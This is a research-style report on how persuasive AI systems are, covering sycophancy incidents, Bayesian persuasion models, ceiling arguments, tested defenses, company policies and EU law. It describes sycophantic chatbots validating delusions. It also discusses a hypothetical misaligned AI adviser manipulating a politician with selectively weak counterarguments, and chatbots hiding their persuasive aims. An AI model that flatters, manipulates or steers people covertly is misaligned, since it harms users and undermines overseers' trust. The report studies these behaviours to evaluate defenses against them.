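The most serious claims about sycophancy come from individual cases. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the April 2025 update, points to a Reddit thread about "ChatGPT induced psychosis". Cheng and colleagues mention high-profile incidents that link sycophantic chatbots to delusions, self-harm and suicide, and some of these have led to lawsuits.

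The reports suggest a plausible mechanism in which someone mentions an unusual belief, the chatbot treats it as an insight, and the person returns with a more elaborate version. Friends would probably express doubt at some point, but a sycophantic chatbot may never do that. In the experiments, people trusted a chatbot more when it took their side, which makes parts of this mechanism more credible. OpenAI has also described an update that made a widely used model behave in roughly this way, validating users' doubts and urging impulsive actions.

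No one can calculate a rate from these reports because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, or how many people with similar beliefs used a chatbot without harm. Dramatic cases are also more likely to reach journalists. Even many true reports could be consistent with chatbots having no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 develops delusions each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million users, that would be 50,000 people a year, and many of them would have chat logs full of their delusions.

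Those logs might show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, which would be a serious failure in itself. But they could not establish that the person would have stayed well with a different chatbot, because the early stages of illness may lead someone to talk to a chatbot for hours.

The modest average effects in the controlled trials don't rule out rare, severe harm. Ibrahim's trial had roughly 340 people in each group, so it would almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000. Companies are better placed to look for such harm. A company could give a new version to a random half of its users for several months and compare how often conversations in each half showed signs of a crisis. The April 2025 update doesn't allow this comparison, because OpenAI released it to everyone within two days and withdrew it within a week.

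## Arguments about how much further stronger optimization could go

Stronger optimization would probably make AI more persuasive than it has been in trials so far, but nobody has measured by how much. Arguments that AI could become much more persuasive rely on methods that researchers have barely tried on people, while arguments against this rely on results from systems with little training in persuasion. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can tell what a persuader is doing and check its claims, a question that a model from economics helps make precise.

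### Persuading a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a sender can influence a perfectly rational receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing. The sender chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. The receiver then updates her belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

A rational receiver's expected belief after a message equals her belief before it:

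$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mu_m = \mu_0$$

Here μ₀ is her initial probability, P(m) is the chance of receiving message m, and μ_m is her probability after receiving it. If she expected the message to raise her belief on average, she would already have a reason to raise it. The sender can't change the average of her updated beliefs, but can choose how they spread around it.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. She convicts nobody if there is no investigation, and 30% of defendants if the investigation always reveals whether they are guilty.

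The prosecutor can do better with a flawed investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people get this report. The judge knows that half of these reports are wrong, but a 50% chance of guilt just meets her threshold for conviction, so she convicts all 60. She is certain that the other 40 are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

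No honest investigation can beat 60%. If c is the share of defendants she convicts, each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, and the average must stay at 0.3, so

$$0.5\,c \le 0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \le 0.6$$

Rationality therefore gives only partial protection. The prosecutor doubles the number of convictions without lying, and the judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. But her prior belief and standard of proof limit how many convictions he can get, however clever he is. If she required 90% certainty, he could get at most 33% of defendants convicted.

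### When the judge misjudges the prosecutor

This ceiling disappears if the judge is wrong about the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose he replaces a quarter of the reports with forgeries that always read "guilty", and she believes every report is genuine. She convicts in all the forged cases and 60% of the others, or 70% overall. If he forges every report, she convicts everyone, and her average belief rises from 30% to 50%.

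Forgery helps the prosecutor much less if the judge knows how common it is. *Persuasion via weak institutions* analyzes a similar problem, in which a political leader sometimes dictates a central bank's report and the firm reading it can't tell when. In the courtroom, the prosecutor could forge up to three in seven reports and still get 60% of defendants convicted, but only by making his genuine investigations more accurate. If he forged any more, a rational judge would ignore every "guilty" report and convict nobody.

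Real people also weigh evidence badly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes training language models to imitate several kinds of imperfect reasoner. One of them follows a formula from the economist David Grether:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\alpha} \times (\text{old odds})^{\beta}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the report is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. The weight a judge gives to evidence is α, and the weight she gives to her prior belief is β. Bayes's rule sets both to 1. If the judge gives too little weight to her prior belief (β = 0.5), the prosecutor could win convictions against about 76% of defendants. That figure would be about 43% if she instead gave too little weight to the evidence (α = 0.5). A good model of someone's errors can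 be valuable to a persuader, but some errors make people harder to persuade.

Results from real conversations suggest that people do misjudge the sender. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, so the side it took was no evidence of whether the theory was true. Yet people's beliefs moved substantially toward whichever side the AI argued. A shift in one direction could be rational, because a well-informed persuader can expect to correct an ignorant listener. Relatedly, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. But this can't easily explain large shifts in both directions. More likely, people didn't take into account that the AI would have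 argued the opposite just as readily.

People also struggle to check claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the paper on debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that a persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt it had "lied or made things up".

### Why the ceiling could be high

Developers can fix a flaw in a program and send the update to every computer, but nobody can do this for people. A technique that exploits a common human weakness could therefore keep working for decades, as many old scams do. However, people differ, so an attack that works on one person may not work on everyone, as it would on identical copies of a program. People can also learn to distrust a particular source, even if the underlying weakness remains.

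Another argument concerns the number of ways to change an input. Gaziv and colleagues worked with images made of 150,528 numbers, and describe nearby images that people see as a different animal as "wormholes". Suppose that, for small changes, a response depends on the image roughly as a weighted sum, with weights w. For a change of total length ε, the best direction and a typical random direction have effects of about

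$$\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 150,528, the best direction is about 388 times as effective as a random one. A person can therefore be unaffected by random noise and still be vulnerable to a carefully chosen change of the same size.

The same calculation shows that nearly every random guess is useless, so such a change is hard to find by trial and error. More dimensions therefore help an attacker who has a good model of the target, but they hinder one who has to rely on responses that are hard to measure. Text can be varied in an enormous number of ways, but it is less suited to this kind of attack because changing a word is visible and often alters the meaning, and readers can judge the result.

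For images, better surrogates have already overcome the search problem. Using robust models increased the effect from a bias of a few points to a change in what most people reported. Something similar could happen with belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles to training a persuader for long conversations: simulating people realistically, and working out which of many messages contributed to the final result. Its method addresses the second by reading signs of belief from the simulated listener's internal outputs after every turn. A trainer can't get such outputs from a person, but a persuader trained on simulated listeners could work on people if the simulation were good enough.

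Most trials on people have involved far less optimization than this. The models that beat champion debaters had only been prompted, and when Hackenburg and colleagues did train for persuasion in 2025, they used one round of data. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most transcripts from the debater trials, partly because people could train more persuasive models on transcripts labeled with persuasion results. The precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show that such training would work well.

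### Trust earned over months

A persuader that people consult every day might not need exceptional arguments. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that human-like AI systems could gain persuasive power by forming lasting relationships with users. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right many times. The AI tries to convince her that a longtime human adviser is undermining her. Over a month, she gets the claim from the AI, from a colleague who relies on the same AI, and from a report the AI helped write. When she asks for evidence against the claim, the AI gives her the weakest counterarguments.

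The politician is like a judge in the courtroom example who has checked a hundred reports, found no forgeries and trusts the next one. If she distrusted the AI, she would also lose its good advice. According to the post, an AI probably won't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to.

The evidence for this scenario is incomplete. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that always gave correct answers, which people could check, became more persuasive over four conversations. Its success rate among people who had disagreed with it rose from 80% to 95%. Across all their experiments, however, people mostly trusted the AI from the beginning and lowered their trust only when they saw it make mistakes. A long record of honesty may therefore matter less than the absence of visible mistakes.

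Kalla's eight-week trial found almost no effect from covert political arguments, but the chatbot had not been optimized and made its arguments only after users raised the topic. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of repeated conversations, notes that researchers often measure changes in attitude only once, immediately after a single exposure. No trial has combined months of live feedback with training to persuade.

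### Why the ceiling could be low

The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that intelligence can't make up for too little information or too few actions. A far superhuman chess program would still lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. An AI that exchanges text with someone sees very little of what happens in their brain. Two computers can show the same picture while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain might take too much computation to simulate.

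This is a strong argument against the possibility of a short message that could make anyone do anything. It is weaker against gradual influence, because salespeople and cult leaders influence people without seeing into their brains. The post's author would be surprised by a system that could do more than match the most persuasive people in history and tailor its approach to each of a great many targets. That is still a very high limit, and it doesn't rule out the scenario with the politician.

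Finding the right message may also be a hard computational problem. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as choosing a set of facts that raises the probability of a claim above some threshold. With 40 facts, there are about a trillion possible sets. Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Grastien (2025) found in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that Wojtowicz's proof was wrong because it used a threshold of complete certainty, for which the problem is easy. Grastien gave a new proof for the general case.

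This result isn't clear evidence that the limit on persuasion is low. If persuasive messages are hard to find but easy to accept, as Wojtowicz argues, then a machine might find messages that no human would, because it can search through more candidates. The machine would also fail in the hardest cases, but ordinary persuasion may seldom involve them.

Larger models have brought only modest gains in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that each tenfold increase in computation added 1.6 points, so at that rate even a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points. This limit applies only to gains from scale. Bocconi University describes similarly modest gains for single messages, but notes that the models had no special training in persuasion and that the limits may shift with better techniques.

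People also resist and forget. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning cut AI's persuasive effect by about 46%, and most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. However, fading doesn't by itself set a low ceiling for repeated contact. If each conversation adds a points and a share r of the total remains by the next one, the effect eventually approaches

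$$\frac{a}{1-r}$$

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, about what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, monthly conversations would build up to about 17 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% remains after a week, and weekly conversations would build up to about 49 points. These figures assume that the twentieth conversation adds as much as the first, which is unlikely once someone has heard the best arguments. Current data don't show whether later conversations add to the effect or only restore what has faded, in which case the effect would never exceed 10 points.

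One small experiment provides better evidence that a chatbot's effect on people's moral views lasted two weeks than that it grew over that time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a test with about 50 people, in which an index of movement toward the chatbot's moral position rose from 0.087 immediately after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index also rose after neutral conversations, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conditions hardly changed.

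### Stafford's argument from facts

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, finds the persuasion trials reassuring because the models persuaded people by giving evidence and arguments, as human persuaders do. In Stafford's view, there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a person's mind. In a later commentary, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, Stafford adds that what people can be persuaded of depends on "what can reasonably be claimed about reality". On this view, the side with the better case has a lasting advantage, because models that lie will lose people's trust and anyone persuaded in one direction will soon hear from the other side.

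The first part of the argument has good support, since conversations about conspiracy theories lost most of their effect when Costello and colleagues removed the evidence and reasoning. But a claim only has to seem reasonable to the listener, and someone who can't check it will accept a much wider range of claims than the facts support. AI has promoted false conspiracy theories about as effectively as it has countered them. It can also mislead with true statements by omitting other facts, which violates the assumption in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model that the sender can't conceal what an investigation finds.

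Loss of trust can limit persuasion, but only if people learn that they were misled. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an assistant that was always wrong won over 56% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. This fell to 35% by the fourth conversation because people saw the correct answer each time. In a later experiment without this feedback, being always wrong did not make the assistant significantly less persuasive.

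Hearing from the other side does not always help either. Kartik and colleagues show that when it is costly to disclose facts that others can verify, each sender may disclose less because others disclose too, and an extra sender can leave the receiver worse off. Stafford acknowledges the pessimistic view that rival camps will invent facts when they can't find any, but expects that enough shared trust will survive.

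### Results that would separate the two views

The most direct test is to train a model on human responses over many rounds, with fresh data each time, and measure each version's effect on new people. If the gains stopped after a round or two, the low-ceiling view would become much more likely. Steady gains would favor the high-ceiling view, especially if they carried over to topics the model wasn't trained on.

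Tests on simulated people can't replace tests on real people. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports that models persuaded simulated clients much better when they could see the client's full profile, and that stronger models gained more from longer conversations. But in the 2025 experiments with real people, personal data increased persuasion by less than half a point.

To study repeated contact, researchers could randomly assign people to one, five or twenty conversations and compare their beliefs months later. To test the politician scenario, they would instead need an assistant that gives good advice for weeks and then makes one harmless false claim, which the researchers would correct soon afterwards. If people accepted the claim no more often than those who heard it from an unfamiliar assistant, earned trust would be less dangerous than in the scenario.

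Strongly held beliefs have been less resistant to persuasion than many people expected. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. Costello and colleagues found that evidence-based conversations lowered belief by 8 points among believers who called their conspiracy theory very or extremely important to their worldview.

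These results are weaker evidence about well-informed beliefs. The facts mostly supported the AI's side in the conspiracy conversations, and few participants in the policy trials were likely to be experts. Jones and colleagues came closer to testing such beliefs when their assistant talked many students out of correct answers they had felt very sure of, but students can feel sure about a physics puzzle without knowing much physics. A better test would have a heavily trained model argue for false claims to people who work on the subject every day and have time to check. If the low-ceiling view is right, the model would mostly fail, however much training it had.

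## Defenses that have been tested and what they leave open

A short warning has cut AI's political persuasion by about half, and limiting an AI to true claims has removed most of its ability to promote conspiracy theories. These experiments did not test the defenses against systems trained to get around them. Warnings can also make people resist accurate information, because people who can't tell true claims from false ones can only become more suspicious of all of them. Independent checks and limits on a persuader's access don't depend on anyone noticing manipulation, but there is less evidence on how well they work.

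### Warnings and training

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand describe two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a chatbot about housing or one of 15 other political questions, and the chatbot argued against any clear view they held. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take.

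*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more pointed warning. People who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with ChatGPT, which was told to change their minds truthfully. Just before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's sources and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

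In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) replaced the warning with a 15-minute game in which participants played a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and picked the replies that a reward model would prefer. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One collected for a charity, one asked for money without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels.

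*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested warnings in a setting without conversation, where people wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences.

| Defense | People in the study | Effect on persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that AI may try to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 3,208 | Down 48% (37% to 60%) |
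| Claim that ChatGPT favors the other party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 2,144 | Down 28% (16% to 40%) |
| Playing a model in training (Fan and colleagues) | 274 | Odds down 42% (4% to 65%) |
| Warning about biased autocomplete (*Biased AI Writing Assistants*) | 2,582 | No reduction detected |

The first result is the best supported, although the reduction averaged only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Knowing which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection. The 48% figure may be too low, because people with extreme opinions tend to give milder answers when asked again. A warning can't prevent that drift, which probably accounts for some of the change among unwarned people. But people who had just read about manipulation may have understated how much their opinions had changed, which would make the figure too high.

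The evidence for the training game is much weaker. The p-value for its effect was 0.045, the money was imaginary, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session. A 42% reduction in the odds of agreeing to pay is also less than a 42% reduction in the number of people who agree. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that gave no reason for wanting money. If the game worked equally well in every scenario, that share would fall to about 22%, a third fewer people. Players rated their understanding of AI more highly afterwards, but this didn't account for their resistance, so it is unclear which part of the game helped.

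Warnings may have failed with autocomplete because the assistant gave people no argument to reject. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. The suggestions also influenced people more when they came through the writing assistant than when they appeared as ordinary text. In conversations, where people had an opponent to answer, those whom DiGiuseppe and Robison had warned wrote more and argued back more.

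Their experiment also shows the main drawback of warnings, which is that they can protect false beliefs. ChatGPT was defending the mainstream view among economists, and the warning cut the share of people who completely reversed their misconception from 34% to 22%. A politician who dislikes what chatbots say about rent control could use the same warning to keep people from changing their minds. The training game likewise made the charity's chatbot less persuasive, as well as the one designed only to get money. There was a hint of better judgment among people who gave money, since those who had played the game gave more to the charity and less to the other chatbot than those in the control group, but the groups were small and the money was imaginary.

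A warning that halves persuasion would be useful against somewhat stronger systems. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated an effect of 15.9 points for a chatbot combining their best methods. Removing 48% of that would leave about 8.3 points, slightly less than the 9.4 points of their average chatbot without a warning. A system twice as persuasive as the combined chatbot would cancel that protection. Such a system might also learn to disarm suspicion, for example by admitting a bias at the start, and the warning would then remove less than 48%.

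### Labels that identify AI

Labels don't seem to reduce persuasion, though they take less effort than warnings and are easier to require by law. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved support by 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that effect.

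PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* notes that the data are from 2024 and that the messages were deliberately factual and logical. Labels might have more effect on emotional appeals, or among people who have since had bad experiences with AI.

A likely explanation is that an "AI-generated" label identifies the author but not the text's purpose. Readers had no reason to think that an expert AI was meant to mislead them. Disclosing the purpose has had mixed results. It weakened a chatbot's influence in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* but had no significant effect on shoppers choosing a book in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*.

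Telling people that they are talking to an AI could even make them easier to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, summarizes experiments with a colleague, Jung, in which a language model argued against people's opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a human. In pilot studies, people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they presumably saw little point in trying to change it.

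Chen and colleagues found no such difference when chatbots discussing immigration claimed to be either human or AI. This may be because people defend their political views against any opponent but rarely care enough about exercise times to argue with a machine. Tomaino's summary gives no effect sizes, so its finding is more a reason to test labels before relying on them than evidence that they do harm.

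Arguing with an AI is a poor way to find out whether it is right, though encouraging people to argue back might help if silence makes them easier to persuade. An MIT Sloan article describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group consultants challenged a language model's advice on a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they pushed harder. The article recommends checking the answer outside the chat.

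### Limits on what the model says

Developers can also restrict the model, which protects people even when they don't notice the manipulation. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing GPT-4o to make only true claims and GPT-5.2's refusals both reduced harmful persuasion more than any warning has. The instruction also did not weaken GPT-4o's arguments against the theories, and a warning has no comparable way to target only the harmful arguments.

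However, an operator can delete an instruction, and anyone with a copy of an open model can train it to stop refusing. A stronger system would also be better at misleading people with true facts.

Fact-checking would also miss much of the persuasion that gets people to act, since information was the least effective strategy in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A chatbot could talk someone into a bad decision by helping them plan it, without making any false claims.

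Another approach is to judge the overall pattern of influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared AI conversations with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same survey again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting change of opinion as a model of legitimate influence because people can accept the process without agreeing on which policies are right.

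In one study, 4,088 Americans either discussed topics from four earlier polls with one of six AI models or chatted about travel instead. The models' instructions did not tell them to persuade anyone. Across 65 policy proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. There was no such pattern among people who had talked about travel.

But the average can stay the same while people move further apart, as when half the participants move up two points and half move down two. Something like this may have happened here. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on the American political questions shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged (up 0.03). The overall spread of opinion increased slightly, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest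 that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

The benchmark is best suited to finding an unexpected tilt in an ordinary chatbot. It would be weak against a system built to manipulate. A company could tilt its model on one of the 65 proposals and hardly change the overall correlation. It could also tilt the model on a new issue that no poll has covered. A model could even deceive people and still move them in the same direction as a poll. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, partly because very different methods of persuasion can produce similar results.

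### Why noticing is not enough

The shopping experiment measured how often people notice that a chatbot is steering them. When the chatbot openly favored the sponsored books, 22% of people reported any bias, compared with 15% when it was instructed to hide its aim. Most of those who reported bias could name a promoted book, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias. Even after a warning and with labels on the screen, many people failed to name a promoted book.

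But someone who notices the bias still doesn't know which claims to reject. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and the user can't tell which. A user who accepts 80% of the claims, true and false alike, believes 64 true ones and 16 false ones. If a warning halves the number of claims the user accepts, that leaves 32 true ones and 8 false ones. The warning reduces true and false beliefs by the same proportion, so one in five of the accepted claims is still false.

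Suppose an independent checker removes 15 of the 20 false claims and wrongly removes 4 true ones. The trusting user then accepts about 61 true claims and 4 false ones. Despite its mistakes, the checker lowers the share of accepted claims that are false from 20% to about 6%, without requiring the user to be suspicious.

Real listeners have some ability to judge claims, especially on subjects they know, but very little on subjects they don't, as Jones and colleagues found with people who were unsure of an answer.

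Stronger optimization widens the gap between the two kinds of defense. If people stop listening once they notice manipulation, optimization will favor manipulation they don't notice. The shopping chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but the researchers had only told it to be subtle. A chatbot trained on thousands of shoppers might hide its aim without losing as many sales.

Making a lie feel true doesn't help a persuader get it past a checker that looks up the facts. But a persuader that can practice against the checker may learn which lies get through, as the simulated prosecutors may have done. A checker is also less independent if it runs on the same model as the persuader or reads only the evidence the persuader supplies.

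### Slower conversations, second opinions and delay

Limiting the length or speed of an AI's messages avoids the need to judge its claims, but the results are mixed. Throttling removed the AI's lead over champion debaters, but shorter replies to conspiracy believers were no less effective. Neither experiment trained a model to be persuasive in few words. A system that could search thousands of drafts for the best 50 words would probably recover some of the persuasiveness that the limit removed. Reranked feeds and the evened-out pictures that Cherep and colleagues tested also gave only partial protection.

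The persuasion trials did not test an independent second opinion. The nearest equivalent, the correction in the conspiracy experiments, came with an admission that the first AI had deceived people. An ordinary second adviser would only disagree, leaving the person to decide whom to believe. MIT Sloan recommends separate "judge agents", AI systems that monitor the first one's output, but this is advice, not a test result.

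These trials also did not test a compulsory delay before an important decision. Data on how persuasion fades suggest that a short delay would do little by itself. If GPT-4o's effect fades steadily to about 40% after a month, the share left after one day is

$$0.4^{1/30} \approx 0.97$$

The persuasive effect may fade faster at first, but forgetting alone is unlikely to protect someone who waits overnight. A delay would help mainly by removing false urgency and giving people time to check the claims or ask a friend. It would help less if the AI kept talking to them in the meantime.

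Limits on access are the most promising defense against a far more persuasive system, because it can't persuade someone it can't reach. A bank could require approval for a large transfer from an employee who has had no contact with the customer's AI adviser. An AI company could require similar approval for decisions about switching off a model. The AI might still influence the approver through the person it advised, so the approver would need to see the original records rather than a summary. This defense also blocks good advice, so it is practical only for a few important decisions.

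### Company policies

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its system for testing models for dangerous capabilities. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures could stop a campaign that OpenAI catches using ChatGPT to mislead voters. But the change also ended OpenAI's commitment to measure how persuasive each new model was and to add safeguards if its persuasiveness exceeded a set level.

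In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result. Because the threshold covers what a model could do, the company has to test models under strong optimization. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind experimented with a chatbot that had only been prompted, so their results give only a lower bound on a model's ability to manipulate.

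### European law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it could cover a chatbot that learned from engagement data to manipulate people. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

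The Act also requires labels, despite weak evidence that they reduce persuasion. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). AI-generated content must also carry a marker that software can read, a requirement that has covered older systems since December 2. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that more than 180 organizations, including OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on this marking. Markers could help researchers and platforms trace a propaganda campaign even if the markers don't make readers more skeptical.

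A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, even if their own frameworks leave it out. The other three risks they must assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But according to an open letter summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties for these models rest on what companies declare about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify it.

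EU enforcement has barely begun. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. National authorities have been slow to prepare, and by March only eight member states had reported setting up the required contact point.

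Manipulation will be especially hard to prove. The EU AI Act's ban applies when a technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and a chat log can't show what they would otherwise have done. A randomized trial can show this for a group of users. The European Commission could use its access to models to run one, comparing a suspect chatbot with a neutral version on a few thousand volunteers. It would probably need outside researchers, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).
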